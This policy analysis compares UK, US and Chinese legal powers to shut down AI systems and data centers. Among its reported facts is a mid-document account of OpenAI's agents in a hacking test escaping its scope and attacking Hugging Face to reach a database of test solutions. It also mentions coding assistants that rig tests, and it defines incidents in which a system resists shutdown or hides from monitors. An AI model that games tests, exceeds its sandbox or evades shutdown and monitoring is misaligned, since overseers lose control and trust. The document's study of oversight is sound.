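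The text required the minister to explain in writing what officials had done, as soon as reasonably practicable, but only when they had used these enforcement powers. This was weaker than the rule Computer Weekly reported, which was that the government would have to give operators as much notice as possible of a planned shutdown. After officials used the powers, the operator could have asked the High Court to confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or to order compensation. An operator that obeyed the first order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. A developer that had lost its chips would not have had the special right to apply to the High Court unless it was also the operator or provider.

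Parliament would have received a report on the order and the reasons for it within seven days, and the minister would have had to try to arrange a debate in each House. This would have been stronger political oversight than the Australian law requires, but it would have come after the shutdown, as it probably must in an emergency.

### The debates and the government's refusal

The Commons considered Sobel's clause on June 16, along with many other amendments. The opening speeches were about fraud, cyberattacks on retailers and Britain's dependence on American cloud companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft had 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, according to Westminster Brief. She cited the American order that withdrew foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable model as evidence that a foreign government could disrupt British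 services. The government had not endorsed Sobel's clause, and the Commons evidently did not adopt it, since Clement-Jones was proposing a similar power in the Lords in September.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* describes Clement-Jones's amendment as an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centers too if national security was at risk. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. He said it would stop a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". Sobel's version applied only after a compromise had happened. A power that worked as Clement-Jones described would let ministers act earlier, but mistakes would be more likely because they would have to judge what a system was about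 to do.

The government rejected the idea that month. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available abroad or somebody developed a similar one there, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a strong objection to using a British shutdown power against a popular American chatbot, because most of the chatbot's computers would be in other countries and British users could probably still reach it through a foreign connection. Deleting a model from a British data center would also leave any copies abroad intact.

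The objection is much weaker if the computers doing the harm are in Britain. If an agent running in Slough is attacking British banks, turning off its machines stops them from attacking, even if the developer has another copy in Ohio. Miotti made a similar argument, saying that the clause would help if somebody used British data centers for cyberattacks. In a post quoted by Computer Weekly, he also said that a country is not "truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot switch off such threats on its own soil. The government could answer that clause 43 might already cover the Slough case, but it would be relying on a disputed reading of a clause written for other emergencies.

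Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords proposal as "a necessary safeguard". He told ITPro that it solved only half the problem because Britain depended too heavily on foreign technology companies. Civo competes with those companies, so he has a commercial reason to say this. Larger providers would probably have more objections, especially to the cost of the equipment and the danger to other customers in a shared building. Sobel's clause did not specify who would pay for the equipment, and it offered no protection like Australia's for providers sued by customers for obeying.

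Sobel also planned an AI Security Bill, which TechRadar said would "effectively halt" the development of superintelligent AI. Such a law would address dangerous training runs more directly, because the government could act before a finished system caused any damage.

### The October amendment and AI companies abroad

On October 19, the government tabled an amendment on AI and cybersecurity incidents. The amendment is meant to help the government learn how these incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The rules would not be complete when the Bill passed, because further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

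MPs had already discussed a more limited proposal in June, which would have required the national cyber-incident team to send technical information about serious AI-related incidents to the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours. Some peers wanted to give the institute legal powers of its own, partly because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The October amendment appears to let the government do more than collect reports. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article critical of the plan, Smith (2026) says the government could inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them carry out tests themselves. Companies that refused could face sanctions. She claims this would apply to AI companies "located anywhere in the world", because a foreign developer could come under the Bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data center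 used its model.

Her account is plausible, but the power would be narrower under this route than the claim suggests. Under the Bill, regulators can designate a company as a critical supplier if it supplies a regulated business and a disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life in Britain. An American developer whose model helped run the electricity grid might meet that test, but a Chinese developer with no important British customers would not, even if its model were more dangerous.

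Smith also worries about losing access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. Britain could lose useful defensive tools if inspections made developers slower to release models there. But a government that depends on foreign models has good reason to find out what went wrong when one causes a serious incident.

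Neither Smith nor Telecompaper describes a power to shut anything down. The amendment could still make a shutdown easier to order, because a developer that became a critical supplier would presumably also become a regulated company under clause 43. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that peers had proposed a simpler route, adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the Bill regulates. Either way, a minister might be able to direct the developer instead of arguing with its cloud provider.

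A foreign developer might respond by withdrawing its model from British customers while continuing to run it in Ohio. The minister could threaten the developer's British revenue but could not send officials to shut down computers in the United States.

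## American bills that would require a shutdown capability

American law doesn't clearly let anyone stop computers in an AI emergency. Legislators have introduced two bills to make companies maintain a shutdown capability, which is the technical ability to throttle, suspend or stop an AI system. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required this of the operators of large computing clusters as well as of developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require it of companies that sell access to AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it.

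### SB 1047's rules for computing clusters

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that are linked by fast data-center networking and can together perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The operator's duties applied when a customer used "compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model".

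A model was covered if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing, at average cloud prices when training began. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 35% of its peak, 10²⁶ operations cost about $79 million, so a model would have needed about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations to meet both tests. The bill set no period for the customer's use. A customer renting 10,000 H100s would take about seven months to use $100 million of computing, and the operator could hardly know on the first day whether the customer would stay that long.

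The operator would have had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. If the customer repeatedly used that much computing, the operator would have had to check again each time. It would also have had to log the IP addresses the customer used to manage its machines, and keep its records for seven years in case the state attorney general asked for them. A California Assembly committee called these "know your customer" requirements. Unlike the federal proposal of January 2024, they covered American customers too.

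The operator also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown of any resources" that the customer was using to train or run models. This wording suits a cloud provider, which would need to know only which machines the customer had rented. It also covered models of any size, so it would have applied to a small but dangerous agent run by a large customer. However, a full shutdown would have stopped the customer's harmless models as well. The bill required developers, but not cluster operators, to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

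The bill did not specify when an operator had to use its shutdown capability, and no official could order it to do so. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model posed an unreasonable risk and asked for an injunction, but the operator's only duty regarding shutdowns was to have the capability. The fines for operators were small. A first violation carried a fine of up to $50,000, which an operator would earn in half an hour by renting out 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Fines for a group of related violations were capped at $10 million.

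### The veto and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He argued in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*.

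His objection is weaker against the cluster rules than against the rest of the bill. Training a very large model takes a very large cluster, so it is sensible to require operators of such clusters to be able to interrupt training. But he was right that size is a poor guide to where a dangerous finished model might run, because a stolen copy could run on a few chips at a provider far too small for SB 1047 to cover.

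A year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up reporting of serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It dropped the duties on cluster operators, including the identity checks and the shutdown capability, and doesn't require developers to maintain a shutdown capability either. CalMatters' summary of the law mentions only one computing cluster, CalCompute, a proposed public cluster for research. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the law a "weaker sequel", and an analysis for the California Assembly (2025) described its approach as "very light-touch".

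### The attack on Hugging Face

The federal bill appeared two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the models combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's systems to reach a database of the test's solutions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part in the attack.

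The attack took place on July 11–13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to its August technical report, OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reported concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The draft on the website of its sponsor, California Democrat Ted Lieu, is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so Lieu was already working on the bill, though the attack may explain why he and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced it when they did. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) gives a second reason: in June, the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used export law against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

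### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover any system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. At $2 an hour per chip, the hypothetical run on 100,000 H100s would cross that threshold on its twenty-first day. The bill doesn't specify which date's prices apply. If DHS used current prices, an old model could cease to be covered as computing became cheaper, even though the model was no safer.

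A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no product would be exempt, regardless of what it was training. DHS could correct some of these problems because it would have to update the definitions of covered systems and companies within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

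DHS could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws.) There are four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
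- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario doesn't require any damage, so officials could act before anyone was hurt. But it might also cover a coding assistant that rigs a test instead of fixing the program, which is fairly common.

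Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system's answers, reducing its compute, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't limit DHS to a fixed list of actions. DHS could therefore presumably tell a developer to cut a suspicious system from 20,000 chips to 2,000 during an investigation, and the remaining chips might be enough to keep a hospital's service running.

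Before issuing an order, the secretary of homeland security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need a hearing or a court's approval. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Unlike the Australian law, the bill sets no time limit on the order itself.

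The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its AI would owe a full year's earnings after 25 days. OpenAI could hold out for much longer. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips it could use at the end of 2025 would cost about $84 million a day, so the maximum fine would raise that cost by about a quarter.

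The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. If Congress doesn't, he can reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control with him as one of their leaders. Democrats also won the Senate, but President Trump could veto the bill. In September he dismissed the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

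### Whether DHS could have acted against OpenAI

If the bill had been law in July, with DHS's rules in place, OpenAI would probably have been a covered company, since it sells access to its models and earns far more than $500 million a year. Its lawyers might have argued that the revenue had to come from the specific model, and that GPT-5.6 had earned nothing in 2025 because it was not yet a product. A court would probably have rejected that reading, because it would leave every new model uncovered until at least the following January.

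The bill applies only to companies that offer AI systems to third parties, but it defines a covered system solely by the cost of the computing. If OpenAI was covered because of the models it sold, DHS could probably also have given it orders about its unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast describes the covered systems more narrowly, as those that companies offer to third parties.

OpenAI's best defense would have been the exception for testing, because the attack began in an internal evaluation that prompted the models to hack. The government could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. The government has the better argument, since otherwise the bill would exempt every system that escapes from a test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the annual updates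 to its definitions do not cover this exception. Congress would be wise to specify that the exception ends when a system affects computers outside the test.

DHS would also have had to identify a covered incident. Nobody has reported deaths or $100 million in damage, so the department would probably have relied on loss of control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it", which would mean the models were pursuing the goal they had been given. But OpenAI said that they had gone beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, and it surely had not planned for them to attack another company's live systems.

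An order on July 21 would therefore probably have been lawful, but it would have come eight days after the attack ended. During the attack, DHS could not have known which company to send an order to, because OpenAI did not yet know the agents were its own. The bill's reporting rule would not have helped, since it gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours. By July 21, OpenAI was already containing the agents, so an order would mainly have served to keep the unreleased model switched off until somebody outside OpenAI had checked the new safeguards.

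Lieu's office also said the bill addressed the problems behind the June action against Anthropic, but it would have helped much less there. Officials were worried that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking, which is not a covered incident unless the system's unintended conduct has already caused deaths or very large losses. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill mentions credible risk only in connection with the milder measures that companies might have to prepare. DHS can issue an order only once an incident "has occurred".

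### The critics and the sponsors

Thierer considers a government kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Reason compares it to a 2010 proposal for emergency control of the internet, which failed partly because people feared for free speech. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry more credible, because a federal judge found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. An administration that wanted to punish a developer could call almost any odd behavior a loss of control. The sponsors can point to the requirements for proportionality, consultation, a report to Congress and judicial review. But the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on Anthropic's designation, and a developer might not survive that long without its main product. A time limit on orders would reduce the danger without delaying them.

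Thierer also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and stop there, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". The bill's sponsors argue that there is currently no minimum, since no law requires developers to be able to stop their own systems. Their argument is partly persuasive, because a company that would do more without a law can still do more with one. The risk of false assurance comes mainly from the lack of testing. The bill requires DHS to check that a shutdown worked after an order, but unlike the rejected British clause, it doesn't expressly require companies to practice one beforehand, so a developer might discover during an emergency that its switch had missed a cluster.

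Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately against a cyberattack. The Hugging Face timeline supports him, although the delay in that case came from finding out whose agents were involved, not from any hearing or consultation in the bill. An order would be more useful against a system that kept misbehaving for weeks, or one whose developer wanted to keep selling it.

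He also warns that the bill would put American developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, had argued in Lieu's press release announcing the bill that it would help American developers. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, meaning that customers will trust a system more if its developer can stop it. Some business customers may instead worry about losing a service they depend on, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill does not expressly protect a company that obeys an order if those customers sue.

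### If the developer refuses or cannot be reached

The German broadcaster DW pointed out that the Act would still rely on the cooperation of private companies. If a developer refused an order, DHS could fine it, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The attorney general could act sooner by seeking a court injunction ordering the shutdown. An injunction can also bind outsiders who know about it and actively help the developer disobey, so a cloud provider that kept the chips running after seeing the injunction might be in contempt of court. DHS itself could not give orders to a provider that only rented out the chips.

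A provider that serves the developer's model through its own platform could itself be a covered company. Microsoft, which has offered OpenAI's models this way, would qualify if it earned $500 million from them. DHS could then order Microsoft to stop serving the models, whether or not OpenAI responded. Other copies would keep running on machines that OpenAI rented directly.

Under SB 1047, the provider would have been able to turn off the developer's machines, but would have had to decide for itself whether to do so. Its contract would probably have allowed a shutdown, as AWS's contract with Parler did. But a provider that had invested in the developer might still have waited for a court order.

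Neither bill would help in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, in which a mid-sized firm loses control of an agent at a colocation site. The firm probably earns too little from AI for the Kill Switch Act to cover it, and the site is probably too small for SB 1047 to cover. Both bills might cover the company that developed the original model, but that company has no control over the agent.

A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. It could apply to a dangerous training run before any incident, but it too is aimed at the developer. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes a much broader proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal, which would require AI companies to hold federal charters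 and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns. A company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems running on it, but not both. Google would have to split its data centers from its AI models, so an official who wanted to stop one of those models could go to the company that owned the data centers rather than the one that built the model.

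## China's licensing and control of cloud and data-center operators

In China, a company needs a government permit to rent out servers or cloud computing, and the government can revoke it. Chinese officials therefore already have considerable power over the companies that run the machines, whereas the American bills would give officials power over AI developers. But China's published laws deal mainly with forbidden information, hacking and unlicensed business, and none expressly lets an official stop a particular training run. When the government shut down much of the country's Bitcoin mining in 2021, it relied mostly on local officials and power companies.

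### The permit to run a data center

The State Council's *Telecommunications Regulations of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2016)* divide the industry into basic services, such as running the public network, and value-added services, which companies provide over that network. According to White & Case's *Breaking barriers*, data-center services are value-added services in class B11, and operators need a permit to provide them. CBL Translations explains that the class also includes infrastructure as a service. A colocation operator and a cloud provider therefore need the same kind of permit. A developer that trains only its own models on its own machines probably doesn't need one, because it sells no telecommunications service.

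A company that operates in one province applies for a permit from the provincial telecommunications bureau, and a company that operates in several applies to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Under the ministry's *Administrative Measures on Telecommunications Business Permits* (2017), officials have 60 days to decide, and a permit lasts five years. Officials can attach special requirements in an appendix, and could presumably use it to make a large data center practice stopping a customer's jobs, but they do not appear to have published any such condition.

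Companies that connect customers to the internet must verify who those customers are, link their management systems to the regulator's and submit business information regularly. They must cut off illegal websites when the regulator tells them to. Every permit holder must report on its business, network and security early each year, and inspectors can examine its documents, visit its premises or monitor its network. In a crisis, an official could therefore expect the operator to know who its customers are, though the measures don't require it to report what each customer is computing.

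The authorities can order a company to suspend business for serious violations such as operating without permission, subletting network capacity or disclosing customers' messages, according to AppInChina's translation of the regulations (2016). They can revoke a permit for serious violations of the rules against spreading forbidden information, attacking networks and disrupting the telecom market. These grounds mostly concern the permit holder's own conduct, so a customer's dangerous training run would not easily fit any of them.

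Suspending an operator would also stop its work for every other customer. Revoking its permit would go further, because the big telecom carriers are not allowed to provide network access to a business without one. The data center would lose its connection even if its owner refused to close, but the chips inside could keep computing. The operator could seek an administrative review or sue, although a lawsuit in China does not normally suspend the decision.

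### Foreign owners and their Chinese partners

China long restricted foreign ownership of data centers. Reed Smith describes a 50% limit, while an official quoted in Yicai Global's *China Lifts Foreign Ownership Caps on Some Telecom Services* said the business was closed to offshore companies except those from Hong Kong and Macau. The two accounts are consistent if, in practice, only investors from those two cities, which have their own trade agreements with the mainland, could own up to 50%.

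In April 2024, the industry ministry announced a pilot program that allows full foreign ownership of data centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits*. The program covers Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan, and Geopolitechs reports that a company must be registered and keep its servers in those areas. By June 2026, the ministry had approved 166 foreign-invested companies, including providers of internet access and information services, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026). A foreign owner still needs a permit, which the ministry can revoke.

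Amazon and Microsoft entered China before the pilot by supplying their technology to Chinese permit holders. Beijing Sinnet Technology operates AWS's Beijing region, Ningxia Western Cloud Data operates AWS's Ningxia region, and 21Vianet operates Microsoft Azure in China. Customers contract with the Chinese company and need accounts separate from those they use elsewhere. In 2017, Amazon agreed to sell Sinnet the physical equipment in Beijing for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). It said Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning some of that equipment. Microsoft says its engineers can access customers' systems in China only with 21Vianet's permission and under its supervision.

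That summer, Sinnet emailed AWS customers in China, telling them to remove software that bypasses internet censorship and warning that it could shut down the services of those who refused. A Sinnet employee told reporters that the notice followed guidance from the police ministry and the telecom regulator. Amazon said Sinnet was responsible for making sure its customers obeyed local law. The episode shows officials reaching cloud customers through the permit holder, although Sinnet relied on the customers to remove the software themselves.

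Chinese officials who wanted to stop a computing job on AWS in China would therefore contact Sinnet. The US government could order Amazon to stop supplying software and support, which might eventually cripple the service, but Amazon may have no way to switch off an individual Chinese customer.

### Duties under the Cybersecurity Law

China's main cybersecurity law dates from 2016, and amendments to it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, the amendments left operators' duties unchanged but specified the penalties for breaching them. The law applies to "network operators", which it defines as the owners and managers of networks and the companies that provide services through them (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), translated by Georgetown University's CSET). This definition is broad enough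 to cover both cloud providers and data-center operators.

Operators must give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when they are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. The law does not define this assistance. It could include telling investigators which machines a customer uses, and the agencies might argue that it includes turning those machines off.

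The law is more explicit about information. An operator that finds a user publishing forbidden material must immediately stop transmitting it, delete it, keep records and report it. If officials find the material first, they must require the operator to do the same. An operator that refuses can lose its permit, and in the worst cases must pay a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan.

Operators also must not knowingly help anyone attack a network. If a cloud provider learned that a customer's AI agent was breaking into banks, it would probably have to stop serving the agent, because the police can fine a company up to 1 million yuan for such help and penalize the managers responsible.

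By contrast, a company that neglects its basic security duties faces only a fine under the article that covers them. The maximum is 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, and applies when the consequences are "exceptionally severe", such as the loss of a critical system's main functions. A provider renting out 50,000 chips would earn that much in less than a day. Its permit is worth far more, but it can lose the permit mainly for violations involving forbidden information or unverified customers.

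The State Council, China's cabinet, can also approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular region. The government cut off most of Xinjiang's internet for about ten months after riots in 2009, long before the law granting this power existed. Like other network cutoffs, such a restriction would take AI services offline but might leave training runs going.

Other security laws add to these duties. Under the Counter-Terrorism Law, officials can order companies to shut down services that carry terrorist or extremist content, and the companies must obey immediately. The National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support intelligence work. The Emergency Response Law lets the government handling an emergency restrict the use of equipment and halt business activities that might make the harm worse. In public security emergencies, the government can also control an area's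 electricity supply.

Under the Cybersecurity Law, the Emergency Response Law applies to cyber incidents that grow into wider emergencies. If a rogue AI agent caused such an emergency, a provincial governor could plausibly use that law's powers to close a data center. This is inferred from general wording, since nobody appears to have reported such a case.

### Stopping one customer's work

The most precise power is in rules the industry ministry issued in 2017. *Public Internet Cybersecurity Threat Monitoring and Mitigation Measures* (2017), translated by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, has technical bodies such as the national computer emergency response team assess a threat and recommend a response. Once telecom officials approve the recommendation, they can tell companies to stop serving a malicious internet address or broadband account. In an emergency, they can telephone first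 and send written notice later. The company must report back, and the technical body checks the result. Anyone who objects has 10 working days to appeal. The Chinese text then gives officials 30 working days to reply, although the translation gives 10.

If an AI agent in a Guizhou data center were attacking Chinese banks from a known address, officials could have the provider stop serving that address within hours, which would end the attack through it. But the agent could keep running on the same chips and might find another way to connect. To stop the computation itself, officials would have to rely on the rules' last category, "other technical measures" that control a threat, or on the Cybersecurity Law's general requirement that operators keep an incident's harm from spreading.

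If the chips are training a model that has not attacked anyone, there is no malicious address to block. The 2023 generative AI rules let regulators suspend a public AI service, but they do not apply to models that the public cannot use. The official's best option may be an article of the Cybersecurity Law that lets provincial departments summon the head of a company whose network poses "relatively significant security risks". The company must then take whatever measures the departments require to remove the danger. Unlike the Australian power, this article does not depend on an incident, but the official would have to argue that a dangerous model makes the network itself a security risk.

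On January 31, 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published a draft law that would expand police powers (NPC Observer, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law 2026 Draft*, 2026). It would require real names from people who rent server space, and would forbid anyone to supply cloud services or leased computing power to customers they know are using the internet to break the law. Police could make providers stop serving phone cards, accounts and lines suspected of criminal use. "Accounts" include network accounts, so the clause might cover a cloud customer's account.

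A broader clause in the draft would let the police and state security agencies require organizations to take "necessary measures" to prevent crime or harm to national security. An official could read that as covering almost any computing job. Nie (2026) warns in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* that the draft would let police impose large fines and up to 15 days' detention without a trial, and that frightened companies would do more than the law required. That fear could speed up cutoffs but also lead providers to drop harmless customers.

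Public consultation on the draft closed on March 2, and Digital Policy Alert's *Business registration requirement in Law on the Prevention and Control of Cybercrime* (2026) still listed it as under consideration. Nie expects the draft to become law by late 2027.

### Control without a published order

Chinese officials may not need any of these provisions to get a state-owned company to act, because an executive whose career depends on the Communist Party would be unlikely to ask for the legal basis of an order. The state must hold at least 51% of any company that provides basic telecom services. The three main carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, also run large cloud businesses, and the Party chooses the carriers' leaders. In August 2015, it had the chairmen of China Telecom and China Unicom swap jobs.

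Private companies also respond to political expectations. During the national college entrance exam in June 2025, several Chinese AI companies stopped their chatbots from answering questions about photographs to prevent cheating. No order was made public, and the companies may have acted on their own. They disabled this one function for a few days and then restored it, all without shutting down their chips, which suggests that they can control a finished product quite precisely.

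The government also influences where companies build data centers. In 2022, it approved eight national computing hubs as part of a plan to move more computing to western provinces with plentiful energy. Projects above a threshold of 5 million kilowatt-hours a year generally need an energy review before construction. That threshold equals an average of about 570 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 430 H100s in ordinary servers. A refusal can stop a cluster from being built, but the review cannot stop a run that is already under way.

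Officials are also connecting data centers so that users can find spare capacity in other provinces. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) reports that a ministry meeting in December 2025 included scheduling computing power among its goals, and USITO's *MIIT released Implementation Opinions on the Innovative Development* describes a plan from June 2026 to further integrate computing and telecom networks. A platform that assigns jobs to data centers could show officials where capacity is free and stop sending work to a suspect site. But such platforms mainly match buyers with sellers, and there is no good evidence that a government employee can use one to end a private company's training run on its own machines.

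In November 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Officials would decide case by case on projects further along (China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*). The government had not announced the policy (eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*), and Reuters relied on two unnamed sources. If they were right, the state can change which chips an unfinished data center installs without publishing a rule, at least when it is helping to pay.

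### The 2021 campaign against cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle and earn new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin computing was in China in September 2019. The industry used a lot of electricity, and the government considered cryptocurrency a financial risk.

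Inner Mongolia acted first against cryptocurrency mining, because it had missed its energy-saving targets. In early 2021, it announced it would close its cryptocurrency mines by the end of April, and in May it opened a hotline for reporting them. It also proposed revoking the telecom permits of companies that mined cryptocurrency. On May 21, a State Council committee said the country would crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading. Its statement on mining was a few words long and set no deadline, so provincial and local officials had to work out what to do.

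On June 9, officials in Changji, a prefecture in Xinjiang, told an industrial park to make its cryptocurrency miners stop by 2 p.m. the same day. On June 18, Sichuan's planning and energy agencies gave power companies a list of 26 suspected mining projects and two days to cut off their electricity. The power companies could carry out this order without the miners' cooperation. The miners were also fairly easy to identify, because many large mines had arranged cheap hydropower with the knowledge of local governments.

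Smaller cryptocurrency mines were harder to find. Officials looked for unusual electricity use and for network traffic to mining pools, which combine the work of many machines. In November 2021, Jiangsu's communications regulator reported about 4,500 internet addresses involved in mining, some belonging to government bodies and universities.

As a result, Bitcoin's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from how fast miners solve its puzzles, fell by about half between mid-May and early July. The state planning agency and ten other bodies issued the formal national notice only in September, after most of the damage to the industry was done. The notice banned new mining projects, ordered existing ones to close gradually, raised their electricity prices and forbade mining disguised as a data center.

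Miners moved much of the computing to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and Bitcoin's total computing power was back to its May level by December. Some stayed in China. Cambridge's estimate of China's share fell from 44% in May to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt so much in a month, so many had probably kept working through the summer and hidden their locations. By late 2025, China's share was about 14%, according to Hashrate Index, a company that tracks the industry. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the region had electricity it couldn't send elsewhere, which gave local power companies a reason to keep selling to miners.

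### Officials who protected the miners

Local officials sometimes helped cryptocurrency miners hide. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, supported a company that ran more than 160,000 mining machines and, from 2017 to 2020, used about 10% of the city's electricity. State television reported that he had his subordinates falsify reports and change how they classified the company's electricity use. The Party expelled Xiao in 2021, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

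His case shows how severely the central government can punish an official who defies it, but also how long a city can hide an enormous computing site. The company had presented itself as a data-processing business, and an AI developer would not need to misrepresent what it does. Local governments have invested heavily in AI data centers and want the tax revenue, so some might be slow to admit that a site was running something dangerous.

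The permit system has had similar problems. In January 2017, the industry ministry began a 14-month campaign against companies that sold data-center and internet services without permits or sublet network capacity through several layers of resellers. A permit holder that has rented its machines to a reseller might not be able to tell officials who is using them.

### Why AI training would be harder to stop

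In 2021, the Chinese government wanted to stop nearly all cryptocurrency mining, so officials could cut power to a whole site if mining was its main business. An AI emergency might involve one training run in a building that also serves hospitals and banks. Officials would have to find the right machines, using signs that are less reliable than the connection to a mining pool that identifies a mining operation. They would also interrupt an industry that the government considers vital to the country's future, whereas mining had few defenders in Beijing.

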